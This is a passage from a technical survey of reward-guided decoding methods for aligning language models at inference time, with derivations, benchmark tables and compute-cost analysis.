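| Token | Logit | Neutral logit | Δ | Reward | Total |
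|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| prefer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| need | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.3 |

The system prompt already shifts the base model toward "prefer", but "want" still ranks first. Tripling that shift moves "prefer" into first place. The learned reward alone, at this weight, would have left "want" ranked first.

The contrastive signal can only amplify an effect that the system prompt already has. If the prompt forbids commas but doesn't change the comma's logit, Δ is zero. If the base model misreads an instruction, the signal strengthens the misreading. The learned reward can in principle fill such gaps, and it seems to contain different information, since Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two signals' token rankings. But SyRuP is less portable because its head reads the internal states of one base model. Each base model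 therefore needs its own head, and the method won't work through an API that returns only logits. The contrastive signal also requires a second run of the base model for every token.

### Rewards hidden in a preference-tuned model

A preference-tuned language model and the model it started from together form a one-pass reward model. DPO takes the earlier formula for the reward-tilted distribution, treats the tuned model as that distribution, and solves for the reward. The reward is the log of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the starting model's, divided by λ, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

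Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. If training had reached the target distribution exactly, then by the exact decoding rule the term for a token v would equal λ · ( V_soft(s, v) − V_soft(s) ). The two models would then encode the soft values, which are hard to estimate from samples, but real training only approximates them.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, use these terms to get more out of the tuned model itself.

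Berdoz and colleagues point out that even a perfectly tuned model can give the worse of two responses a higher probability. Suppose the worse response is 100 times as likely under the starting model, and the better one has a reward 3 points higher. At λ = 1, tuning multiplies the better response's relative odds by only about 20, so the worse response is still about five times as likely. Their decoder therefore picks the token with the highest ratio π_tuned(v | s) / π_start(v | s), rather than the token most likely under the tuned model.

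This fails without a safeguard, because a token whose probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.01% has a ratio of 100 and would outscore every sensible word. The decoder therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. In tests with four models and six preference datasets, the method had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations. With one Llama model on UltraFeedback, it scored 2.21, against 0.68 for greedy decoding from the tuned model and 0.85 for the better of two samples, which takes about the same amount of computation. The method requires a model that has already been trained on preferences, so it can improve on that training but not replace it.

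### How this differs from mixing two language models

The log-ratio can also guide a third model, as in DExperts, and a small pair can then steer a large base model. All these rules add up log-probabilities from several language models, so they may look like ways of averaging models. The difference is in what the added term measures. Take the same three candidates, and suppose that preference training moves a small model from the second row of this table to the third:

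| | want | prefer | need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Small model before preference training | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Small model after preference training | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Base model × small model before | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| Base model × small model after | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| Base model × ratio of after to before | 45% | 48% | 7% |

Multiplying by the untrained small model is plain mixing. It favours tokens to which both models assign high probability, so "want" gains. The row below it uses GenARM's rule at λ = 1. "Want" gains there too, even though preference training more than doubled the small model's probability for "prefer", because the rule counts the small model's general tendencies as reward. Only the ratio removes those tendencies and keeps what the model learned from preferences.

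In practice, GenARM's training can overcome much of this. Xu and colleagues used β_r = 0.05 in their main test, so two responses must differ by 20 in log-probability for their rewards to differ by 1 in the loss. This pushes the reward model far from its starting point. Leaving out the starting model also means a decoder needs one extra model instead of two. The distinction affects how to read later comparisons, because the version of GenARM that Kim and colleagues tested against SyRuP defines its training reward as a log-ratio to the starting model.

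When a small pair guides a large model, the ratio's soft values still describe how the small starting model would finish the response. An opening that the small model usually continues badly therefore gets a low score, even if the large model would continue it well.

Adding scores token by token also requires the models to divide text in the same way. If the base model's next candidate is "pre", the beginning of "prefer", and the scorer's vocabulary has only the whole word, the scorer has no score for "pre". Troshin and colleagues therefore chose scorers with the same tokenizer as the base model, such as TinyLlama for Llama 2. SyRuP and Alignment-Aware Decoding always meet this requirement because their scores come from the base model or from two versions of one model. A reward model that returns one number per text can use a different tokenizer, because the decoder can convert each candidate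 back to plain text and retokenize it for the reward model, but this requires one run per candidate.

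## Selecting among sampled blocks and whole responses

A reward model that returns one score per text is better suited to comparing drafts than to comparing tokens. The base model samples several candidate texts, the reward model scores them, and the decoder keeps the best. Most such methods only need to rank the candidates, so they don't have to put rewards and logits on a common scale. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time Alignment with Reward-Guided Tree Search*, criticise ARGS for depending on this scaling. Rewards have no fixed range, so the same λ can make the reward outweigh the base model's logits in one case and have little effect in another.

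The methods differ mainly in how much text the base model generates before the reward model scores it. This is the whole response in best-of-N and a few dozen tokens in most of the others.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N samples N complete responses independently, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The reward model scores only finished responses, which is what it was trained to do. N plays the role of λ. Setting N = 1 gives the base model's output, and increasing N shifts the output further toward high rewards.

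The divergence from the base model has a simple formula. Assume that no two responses tie, and let u be the share of the base model's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N · uᴺ⁻¹, because any of the N samples can be the winner and the other N − 1 must all score lower. This density is also the ratio between the best-of-N probability and the base probability, so

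KL = ∫₀¹ N uᴺ⁻¹ · log( N uᴺ⁻¹ ) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, log N is 2.77 and (N − 1)/N is 0.94, so the divergence is about 1.84. With 1,000 samples it rises to only 5.9, and it doesn't depend on the length of the responses.

Ties make the true divergence smaller than the formula gives, so Mudgal and colleagues use the formula as an upper bound. The difference matters for constraints that a response either meets or fails. If the base model meets a constraint 20% of the time, the best of 16 samples meets it 97% of the time, provided the scorer can recognise success. The divergence in this case stays below log 5 ≈ 1.61 however large N gets, while the formula keeps growing. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time reaches only 15% with 16 samples.

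Mudgal and colleagues cite a theoretical result that best-of-N is almost optimal, meaning that its average reward is close to that of the reward-tilted distribution at the same divergence. This is a good approximation for normally distributed rewards, where the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean and the optimum is 1.92. Best-of-N does worse in the earlier example, where a pretrained model rambles 90% of the time (reward 0), answers adequately 9% of the time (reward 1) and excellently 1% of the time (reward 3). The best of 16 has an average reward of 1.11, while the reward-tilted distribution reaches 1.49 at the same divergence. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so an excellent answer gets no more weight for being 2 points ahead of an adequate one than it would for being 0.1 ahead.

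### Blockwise best-of-K

Best-of-N discards a whole response even if only its ending is bad. The blockwise version of Controlled Decoding chooses more often:

1. The base model samples K continuations of M tokens each.
2. The value function scores the text so far together with each continuation.
3. The decoder keeps the continuation with the highest score and repeats the process until the one it keeps ends the response.

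Each choice is a small best-of-K, so the bound on the divergence is the best-of-K formula times the number of blocks. For a response of L tokens, it is

KL ≤ ( log K − (K − 1)/K ) · ⌈L/M⌉

where ⌈L/M⌉ is L/M rounded up. Unlike the bound for best-of-N, this one grows with length. With K = 6 and blocks of 32 tokens, it passes 10, the limit Mudgal and colleagues set for their comparisons, in the eleventh block.

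When the reward was response length, blockwise selection with K = 6 reached about the same length and divergence as the best of 50 whole responses. This is plausible because each choice among six candidates adds 0.96 to the bound on divergence, so three blocks give a total of 2.88, close to the 2.93 for best-of-50. Blockwise selection requires the base model to generate only as much text as six whole responses, because it can combine good blocks from different candidates.

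Blockwise selection improved substantially on the base model for both summaries and helpfulness and harmlessness, but didn't match best-of-N. It did match best-of-N in the transfer test with a larger base model. Noise in the value function is the likely reason it fell short elsewhere. Even on length, blockwise selection did much worse with CD-FUDGE than with CD-Q, and Mudgal and colleagues found that CD-FUDGE's predictions of length were far noisier.

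On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same divergence. A simplified calculation shows how noise in the scores could produce this. Suppose each part of a response adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the final reward, with a standard deviation of 1 for the whole response, and the decoder chooses among four candidates per block. In the last column, every score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

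| Blocks per response | Bound on KL | Reward gained, exact scores | Reward gained, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 4.12 | 1.00 |

Candidates for a short block differ little in true value, so noise in the scores largely determines which one is selected, yet each selection adds just as much to the bound. Selecting the best of 34 whole responses gives the same bound as selecting four blocks. Both methods gain about 2.1 with exact scores, but with noisy scores selecting whole responses gains 1.5 and selecting blocks only 0.9. This fits the experiments, in which block selection kept up with best-of-N on length, which CD-Q predicted well, but not on helpfulness.

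However, part of the disadvantage of small blocks may come from the measurement. Mudgal and colleagues plot the bound for blockwise selection instead of the actual divergence. Samples of a very short block are often identical, and the bound then overstates how far the output has moved. They didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the efficiency advantage over best-of-N would disappear.

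Another of their experiments is relevant to instructions about length. Selecting blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made responses longer. Subtracting a length score kept length roughly unchanged but reduced the gains in helpfulness and harmlessness. A decoder can make this trade-off without retraining, but it needs a signal that the user wants a short answer.

### Looking ahead before choosing a token

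Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, still choose one token at a time, but the base model writes ahead before anything is scored. For each of the top-k candidates, it adds up to 32 tokens by greedy decoding. The decoder then picks the token with the highest

score(v) = log p(v | s) + λ · h( s, v, lookahead )

where h can be a reward model or a program that checks a constraint. The lookahead text serves only to score the candidate, and the decoder discards it afterwards.

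This addresses the problem that a partial response can stay within a word limit until it is too late to plan a shorter answer. Huang and colleagues tested DeAL on summarising 176 news articles in at most ten words each. Human annotators judged whether the summaries were faithful to the articles.

| | Falcon 7B: within limit | Falcon 7B: faithful | MPT 7B: within limit | MPT 7B: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
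| Limit stated in prompt | 16% | 79% | 3% | 86% |
| DeAL, limit not in prompt | 44% | 48% | 53% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 72% | 53% | 86% |

Guidance greatly improves compliance, and for Falcon, combining it with a prompt clearly works best, presumably because a model prompted with the limit generates better candidates. In a second test, the models had to write a sentence containing three to five given keywords. DeAL raised the share of sentences containing all of them from 62% to 80% for Falcon and from 30% to 51% for the weaker Dolly model.

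A ten-word limit is convenient because 32 tokens of lookahead cover about eleven words. For a 200-word limit, the base model would have to generate hundreds of tokens for every candidate at every step. A single greedy continuation is also a crude estimate of a token's value, because it ignores the other ways the response could continue.

Looking ahead during decoding can work far better than reranking finished responses. On a set of harmful questions, Huang and colleagues used a harmlessness reward to rerank the results of beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step. Of the chosen answers, 40% were harmless, compared with 43% without guidance. Beams often differ by only a few words, so the reranker probably had little to choose from. DeAL, which looks ahead, reached 100% with the same reward, but the same setting lowered the share of helpful answers on HH-RLHF from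 33% to 23%.

### Replacing weak drafts

DARWIN, the method of Hung and colleagues, generates several drafts in parallel. The base model first rewrites the user's instruction in several ways, by rephrasing it or adding detail, and each version guides its own draft. Every 40 tokens, the reward model scores all the drafts, and the decoder replaces each one outside the top k with a copy of a randomly chosen top-k draft. When the drafts are finished, DARWIN archives the rewritten instructions that repeatedly led to top drafts and outscored their predecessor, and it starts the next round from this archive.

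The reward model always scores drafts against the original instruction. If a rewrite turns a request for a story about cats into one about dogs, the resulting drafts should score badly and be discarded. This safeguard works only if the reward model detects the change. A change of subject is easy to detect, but a rewrite that drops a word limit may well produce a longer draft with a higher score.

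The ablations on AlpacaEval 2 suggest that replacement is more useful than rewriting. For the same number of drafts, replacement without rewriting had a better length-controlled score than the full method, while rewriting mainly made responses longer. Keeping k above 1 preserves some drafts that look worse now but may end better. This protects only modestly against misleading prefix scores, since the method never restores a discarded draft. *W2S-AlignTree* instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to earlier branches and try other continuations.

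### Resampling until a segment is good enough

Blockwise selection samples K candidates even if the first is already excellent. CARDS, the method of Li and colleagues, draws one segment at a time and stops as soon as it accepts one. Its segments end where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, which makes them easier for an ordinary reward model to judge, or after a maximum length such as 32 tokens. With guidance strength λ, the decoder accepts a segment with probability

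min( 1, exp( λ · ( r(x, text including the segment) − τ ) ) )

and otherwise discards it and samples another. With λ = 2, a segment that reaches the threshold τ always passes, one that falls short by 0.2 passes 67% of the time, and one that falls short by 1 passes 14% of the time.

Exact rejection sampling would use the highest possible reward in place of τ, but that value is unknown, and almost every sample would be rejected. The lower threshold makes sampling practical but changes the target. All segments above τ are equally likely to be accepted, so the method gives no further preference to those with higher rewards.

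The threshold rises as the response grows, because longer prefixes tend to score higher:

τ(t) = r₀ + t · ( r* − r₀ ) / n

Here t is the number of tokens so far, r* is the target reward, and n sets how quickly the threshold approaches it. The threshold starts at r₀, slightly above the reward model's score for the prompt alone, because Li and colleagues consider early segments more important. A higher r* means more resampling. If the base model rarely writes segments that score that high, the decoder can spend a long time on one segment, so practical versions need a limit on the number of attempts.

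### Spending more samples on the opening

Quamar and colleagues keep the block size fixed and vary the number of candidates per block. Their method, AdaSearch, samples many candidates for the first block and fewer for each later one. In their example, the user wants a pep talk for a teenager who feels worthless and wants to quit school. With three candidates for each of four blocks, the best opening begins "School feels useless now". A schedule of 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates has the same total, but its larger first round includes an opening that begins "I'm proud you spoke up", and the whole response scores higher.

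They tested eight models on two harmlessness datasets, positive film reviews and school arithmetic. GPT-4.1 compared the responses with unguided ones. With the same computing budget, AdaSearch had a higher win rate than best-of-N in 31 of 32 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF, for example, it won 78% of the time and best-of-N 69%. A beam search version allowed a direct comparison of schedules on HH-RLHF:

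| Win rate over unguided output | More samples early | Equal | More samples late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.6% | 76.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.6% | 76.9% | 73.1% |

These results differ from those of Mudgal and colleagues, who found that selecting blocks did worse than best-of-N on the same kind of task. Mudgal and colleagues compared the methods at equal divergence from the base model, while Quamar and colleagues compared them at equal computation. For the same amount of sampled text, choosing four times can move the output up to four times as far from the base model as choosing once. Whether selecting blocks does better therefore depends on whether computation or divergence is more tightly limited.

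Quamar and colleagues justify sampling more candidates in early blocks by the large variance of scores in the first block. That variance alone doesn't support a schedule as steep as 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates per block. If scores are normally distributed with the variances they measured, sampling three candidates in each of the four blocks gains slightly more in total, partly because the steeper schedule has only one candidate to choose from in the last block. The opening probably also matters because it determines what kind of response the base model goes on to write.

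The authors expect other tasks to need other schedules, such as a story with a plot twist or code with a final return statement. An instruction to end with a question is a similar case. Samples drawn for the opening can't help much there, so it would make more sense to increase the number of samples toward the end.

### Energy-Based Decoding

Blockwise methods never revise a block once they have kept it. Energy-Based Decoding, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, scores only complete responses and repeatedly rewrites their endings:

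1. The base model writes four responses. Their mean reward and standard deviation serve to standardise all scores for this prompt, and the best of the four becomes the current response.
2. The decoder divides the current response into 12 blocks and picks one of the block boundaries at random.
3. It keeps the text before this cut, and the base model writes a new ending.
4. The reward model scores the new response as a whole. The decoder accepts it with probability min( 1, exp( λ · ( S_new − S_old ) ) ), where S is the standardised score, and otherwise keeps the old one.
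5. Steps 2 to 4 run 12 times in total.

The default λ is 3.5. A better response always replaces the current one. A response that is 0.2 standard deviations worse replaces it half the time, and one that is a full standard deviation worse replaces it 3% of the time. The method has to accept some worse responses because its purpose is to sample from the reward-tilted distribution rather than find the highest-reward response.

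The acceptance rule doesn't contain the base model's probabilities, although the target distribution does. They cancel. The general Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts a move with probability min(1, ratio), where the ratio compares the two responses' target probabilities and the chances of proposing each from the other:

ratio = [ π*(new) · Q(new → old) ] / [ π*(old) · Q(old → new) ]

Write a for the text before the cut, b for the old ending, b′ for the new one and c for the probability of choosing this cut. Then

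ratio = [ p(a) p(b′ | a) exp(λ S_new) · c p(b | a) ] / [ p(a) p(b | a) exp(λ S_old) · c p(b′ | a) ] = exp( λ · ( S_new − S_old ) )

An ending that is ten times as likely under the base model has ten times the weight in the target, but the base model also proposes it ten times as often. The acceptance rule therefore leaves out the base model's probability, which would otherwise be counted twice. This is correct only if the new endings are sampled from the same distribution as the target's p, with the same temperature and length limit.

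It also requires c to be the same in both directions, and the published algorithm doesn't ensure this. Suppose the current response has 120 tokens, so boundaries fall every 10 tokens, and the decoder cuts at token 50. If the new response has 96 tokens, its boundaries fall every 8 tokens, so the reverse move can't cut at token 50. The exact rule would reject this move. Wang and colleagues note that cuts that depend on the response need a correction. Choosing cuts from a fixed list of token positions would solve the problem.

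Even with that repair, 12 steps wouldn't reach the target. The process is only guaranteed to approach it as the number of steps grows without limit. In the example with rambling, adequate and excellent answers, the target at λ = 3 gives the excellent answer a probability of 97%. If every step rewrote the whole response, the decoder would draw 16 responses in total, with a 15% chance that at least one was excellent. Keeping a good beginning improves these odds when a response can be improved in parts. But if the start is one of 12 possible places to cut, about 35% of runs never cut there, so their first block still comes from the initial four drafts.

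Wang and colleagues report that accuracy levelled off at around 12 steps, so further steps no longer helped on that task. This plateau does not show that the output had reached the target distribution.

The method makes pretrained models behave more as if they had understood the task. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems whose answers had to appear in a box, the share of Llama 3 8B's responses that contained a boxed answer rose from 3.2% to 28.5%. For a Llama 3.1 8B model with a little instruction tuning, it rose from 51% to 73%. The size of the reward model made little difference to accuracy on these problems. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the base model, accuracy was 72.0% with a reward model of 0.6 billion parameters and 72.2% with one of 8 billion.

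The main experiments omit the most informative comparison, best-of-N. They include only unguided decoding and Power Sampling, which sharpens the base model's distribution without a reward model. Energy-Based Decoding scores 16 responses per prompt, so best-of-16 with the same reward model would be the natural control. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from rewriting endings and how much from picking a good draft.

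### Adding tokens the base model did not propose

Selection can only pick from what the base model has sampled. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) try to overcome this limit by using the reward model to propose tokens as well as to score text. Their method, GGRO, measures the entropy of the next-token distribution. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, the decoder inserts a token proposed using the reward model, and the base model then continues until the entropy exceeds the threshold again.

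To find that token, GGRO represents each token in the draft as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary. The gradient of the reward with respect to this list estimates how much the reward would change if another token replaced the current one. One backward pass through the reward model gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, and the decoder picks the token with the highest estimate. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would favour tokens that lower the reward, which contradicts the text.) GGRO repeats the replacement several times for each segment, computing a new gradient from the latest version, and keeps the version with the highest reward.

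The estimates are rough because swapping one word for another is not a small change. Sampling tokens in proportion to the estimates often produced incoherent text, so Lin and Zhang always choose the token with the highest estimate. At their preferred threshold, inserted tokens make up just under 10% of a response. The method requires access to the reward model's weights, and in its simplest form the reward model must also share the base model's vocabulary.

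The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first column of the table covers harmful requests for which an attacker has already written the beginning of a compliant answer, and the model has to continue it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the HH-RLHF responses. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam questions.

| | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | HH-RLHF rating | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
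| Unguided | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 4.4% | 8.41 | 50.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 54.0% |

GGRO's clearest advantage is in the attacks, where the limit of selection should matter most. Once the base model has begun to comply, it may hardly ever stop, so even 64 samples can all be harmful, whereas inserting one token can redirect the response. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradients and sampled the segments normally, successful attacks rose from 26% to 38%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only about one point. With a 3-billion-parameter base model and a weaker reward model, GGRO did barely better than CARDS, with 59.4% of attacks succeeding compared with 60.5%.

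Inserting a token with certainty adds −log p(v | s) to the KL divergence from the base model. A token with a base-model probability of 0.01% therefore adds 9.2, while choosing the best of 64 whole responses sampled from that model adds at most 3.2. A single insertion could be worth the added divergence when an instruction calls for an unusual opening or format, but Lin and Zhang's benchmarks don't test such instructions. The gradient also comes from the same reward model that scores the result, so if that model doesn't penalize a broken format, the gradient won't steer GGRO toward the token that would fix it.

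## The computational cost of guidance

Guided decoding has four computational demands: arithmetic, latency, memory, and training the scorer. A method can do well on one and badly on another. Arithmetic is the number of operations per response, which limits how many users a server can handle. Latency is how long one user waits for a response. Memory is how much data the GPU has to hold while it generates. These three apply to every response, but the scorer is trained only once.

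### Counting operations

A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. An 8-billion-parameter (8B) base model therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, and a 1B reward model needs about 2 billion for each token it reads. The following estimates are in billions of operations per token of the final response:

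| Method | Base model | Scorer | Relative to plain decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten candidates scored separately, 8B reward model | 16 | 160 | 11 |
| Ten candidates scored separately, 1B reward model | 16 | 20 | 2.25 |
| All candidates in one pass, 1B autoregressive reward model | 16 | 2 | 1.13 |
| Best-of-16, 1B reward model | 256 | 32 | 18 |

The estimates assume that both models store their internal states for earlier tokens and process only new ones. Without this cache, the total in the third row would rise from 2.25 to about 127 times the compute of plain decoding for a 200-token response.

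They also leave out the prompt, which matters when a developer's instructions are long. With a 2,000-token system prompt and a 200-token response, plain decoding processes 2,200 tokens. Best-of-16 can process the prompt once for all 16 samples, so it takes about 2.7 times as much arithmetic as plain decoding, instead of 18 times.

The compute needed for best-of-N also depends on how often the base model succeeds. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* that if a single sample is good with probability σ, then N samples include at least one good one with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᴺ. Reaching a 90% chance takes 11 samples if the base model succeeds 20% of the time, but 230 if it succeeds 1% of the time. With a 1B scorer, these take about 12 and 259 times the arithmetic of plain decoding. Token-level guidance needs the same compute per token however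 weak the base model is, although it may not work as well with a weak one.

### Why waiting time differs

To generate a token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, an 8B model takes up 16 GB, which an Nvidia A100 GPU reads in about 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.05 milliseconds, so a GPU serving a single user spends most of its time moving data.

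Scoring ten candidates in one batch requires reading the reward model's weights only once. An 8B reward model then adds about 8 milliseconds to each step instead of 80, so the user waits about twice as long as with plain decoding instead of 11 times as long. A 1B reward model adds about 1 millisecond whether it scores one candidate or ten, so for a single user an autoregressive reward model is hardly faster than an ordinary one of the same size. On a busy server, each reading of the weights already serves many users. Beyond roughly 150 tokens per reading, arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, and operation counts become a better guide to decoding time.

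Best-of-N benefits most from batching because its samples don't depend on each other. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, note that best-of-N's waiting time grows only modestly with N, while beam search has to wait for all its candidates at every step. But best-of-N can't show the user anything until the longest sample is finished and scored, whereas a token-level method can display each word as soon as it is chosen.

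Guidance needs extra memory mainly for the scorer's weights, which take about 2 GB for a 1B model and 16 GB for an 8B one. Sampling in parallel also takes memory, because each response needs its own cache. For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so 16 responses of 1,000 tokens need about 2 GB.

### Measurements on one base model

Kim and colleagues timed SyRuP and several competing methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with these results:

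| Method | What runs besides the base model | Time per token | Relative time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | Nothing | 24.4 ms | 1.00 | 2.9 GB |
| SyRuP, reward head only | A small network on the base model's internal states | 25.5 ms | 1.04 | 3.1 GB |
| SyRuP, contrastive signal only | The base model again, with a neutral prompt | 49.1 ms | 2.02 | 3.0 GB |
| Full SyRuP | Both | 53.0 ms | 2.18 | 3.1 GB |
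| GenARM | One pass of an autoregressive reward model | 68.2 ms | 2.80 | 6.4 GB |
| ARGS | A reward model on each of ten candidates | 125.0 ms | 5.13 | 10.2 GB |
| DeAL | Eight tokens of lookahead for each of ten candidates, then a reward model | 410.3 ms | 16.83 | 10.4 GB |

The reward head adds very little computation because the base model has already done most of what it needs. On its own, it achieves only about a quarter of full SyRuP's gain in judged quality. Most of the extra time goes into the second run of the base model. That run uses the same weights, so SyRuP needs hardly any extra memory.

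The measured ratios are quite different from those expected from the operation counts. If the reward models were as large as the base model, GenARM would take 2 times the arithmetic of plain decoding, ARGS 11 times and DeAL about 170 times. DeAL's measured ratio is a tenth of its estimate, presumably because its ten lookaheads run in parallel. GenARM's is higher than its estimate, and software overhead is a likely reason. An A100 could read the weights of a 1.5B model in about 1.5 milliseconds, so most of the 24.4 milliseconds for plain decoding was probably overhead too. All of these ratios could change on a well-optimised server.

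Time per token also doesn't account for response length. On Kim and colleagues' main benchmark, responses averaged 278 words with plain decoding, 318 with SyRuP and 395 with GenARM. If token counts were proportional to word counts, a response took about 2.5 times as long with SyRuP as with plain decoding, and about 4 times as long with GenARM.

Kim and colleagues left best-of-N out of this comparison because the compute it needs depends mainly on the number of samples. The table therefore can't show whether SyRuP needs less compute than sampling a few whole responses in parallel.

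### Energy-Based Decoding against plain decoding

Wang and colleagues describe Energy-Based Decoding, which repeatedly rewrites the ending of a draft, as efficient because it is faster than Power Sampling, another slow method. They list plain decoding only as a reference. Measured against that, the method is expensive:

| Seconds per question | Maths, science and code: plain | Maths, science and code: guided | Ratio | Open-ended: plain | Open-ended: guided | Ratio |
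|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2 | 80.5 | 13 | 15.4 | 540.0 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.2 | 66.2 | 8 | 24.2 | 653.8 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 93.5 | 10 | 9.4 | 205.2 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 11.6 | 127.8 | 11 | 21.2 | 414.8 | 20 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 28.2 | 626.0 | 22 | 28.5 | 901.7 | 32 |

With guidance, a user of Qwen3 8B Base would wait almost seven minutes on open-ended tasks instead of 21 seconds. The method generates four full drafts and then 12 new endings that average a little over half a response in length, for a total of about 10.5 responses. This is close to most of the guided-to-unguided ratios for maths, science and code. The higher ratios on open-ended tasks may mean that guided responses were longer.

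Wang and colleagues didn't use vLLM, a program for fast batched generation, so a better implementation could reduce these times. But each new ending depends on whether the decoder accepted the previous one, so the 12 rewrites have to run one after another. Even if the four drafts ran in parallel, a user would wait while the model generated about 7.5 responses' worth of text. Best-of-16 scores the same number of responses but can generate them all at once.

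A larger reward model takes more memory but not necessarily more time. With Qwen2.5 7B on Math500, replacing the 0.6B reward model with an 8B one raised memory use from 16.4 GB to 29.6 GB, while the time per question fell from 66 to 51 seconds. Generation accounts for most of the time because it takes a separate pass for each token, while scoring a finished response takes a single pass.

These times are too slow for a chat service, but they are less of a problem for Wang and colleagues, who want to evaluate pretrained models. At 415 seconds per question, the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval take about 93 hours of GPU time, or 12 hours on the eight GPUs they used, which is tolerable for a test that runs once.

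### Guiding fewer tokens

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to call the scorer less often. Liu and colleagues tried guiding only every second or every fourth token, scoring the 20 most likely candidates each time. The rewards were at least as good as with guidance at every token, at the same divergence from the base model. Guiding every token took 2.7 times as long as guiding every fourth on summaries, and 4.4 times as long on dialogues. Based on the operation counts, the ratios should be about 2.6 and 2.0. Scoring a quarter as often can't make decoding more than four times faster, so something else, perhaps response length, must have contributed to the difference on dialogues.

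Hu and colleagues let the base model's uncertainty decide where to guide:

1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities, and the decoder computes their entropy.
2. If the entropy is below a threshold, the decoder samples a token as usual.
3. If it is above the threshold, a value model scores the ten most likely tokens and guides the choice among them.

The best entropy threshold was around 1.0 for nearly all models and tasks. A choice between three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% has an entropy of 1.03, so the decoder would guide it. Choosing tokens by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, by position or by the model's attention patterns. When the share of guided tokens was small, guiding only the first tokens did almost as well as choosing by entropy on safety tests, but not on helpfulness.

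Hu and colleagues estimate that, with a value model as large as the base model, guiding every token takes about 10 times the compute of a normal run, and guiding 20% of tokens takes about 2 times. They found that guiding 20% was usually enough to match best-of-8. Their estimates leave out the base model's own run and the unguided tokens, which the value model still has to process to keep its cache complete. Adding 1 for the base model's run and 0.8 for the unguided tokens brings the total for 20% guidance to 3.8 times plain decoding. Best-of-8 with the same value model takes 16 times, 8 for generating and 8 for scoring, so guidance still uses only about a quarter of the compute.

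A version of best-of-N that guided each sample in this way needed fewer samples than ordinary best-of-N for the same quality. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, it cut sampling time from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds for Qwen3 1.7B and from 51.5 to 2.7 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B, but roughly doubled memory use. The tests used a batch size of 1. If that also meant drawing one sample at a time, ordinary best-of-N lost its main advantage, which is that its samples can be drawn in parallel.

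Entropy is a risky signal for deciding when to apply guidance in instruction following. In the earlier example, "want", "prefer" and "need" had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, which gives an entropy of about 0.83. The decoder would not apply guidance to this choice, even if the user had asked for formal English. If an instruction forbids commas and the base model is almost certain that a comma comes next, the decoder also skips guidance, so guidance cannot prevent the comma. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects later on.

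A decoder can also use less compute on easy prompts. Huang, Damani and colleagues trained a small network to predict how likely each decoding strategy is to solve a problem. Their system subtracts penalties for tokens and time from that probability, then picks the strategy with the highest score. On maths problems, this gave higher accuracy than any fixed strategy for a given use of tokens and time. The experiments didn't test open-ended requests, where the network would have to predict a reward or a preference judgement instead of whether an answer is correct.

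### Drafting with a small model

Speculative sampling speeds up ordinary decoding by using the processing power that sits idle while a GPU reads weights. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If p is the large model's probability for a token and q is the draft model's, the decoder accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it discards the remaining draft and samples a replacement from the positive part of p − q, renormalised. This rule makes the output follow the large model's distribution exactly.

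Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, turn this into a form of guidance. They train the draft model on preferences and keep a copy from before that training. Let q₀ be the copy's probability for a token and q₁ the trained model's:

1. The trained draft model proposes several tokens by sampling from q₁.
2. The base model computes its own probabilities p for all of them in one pass.
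3. The decoder accepts each token in turn with probability min(1, p/q₀).
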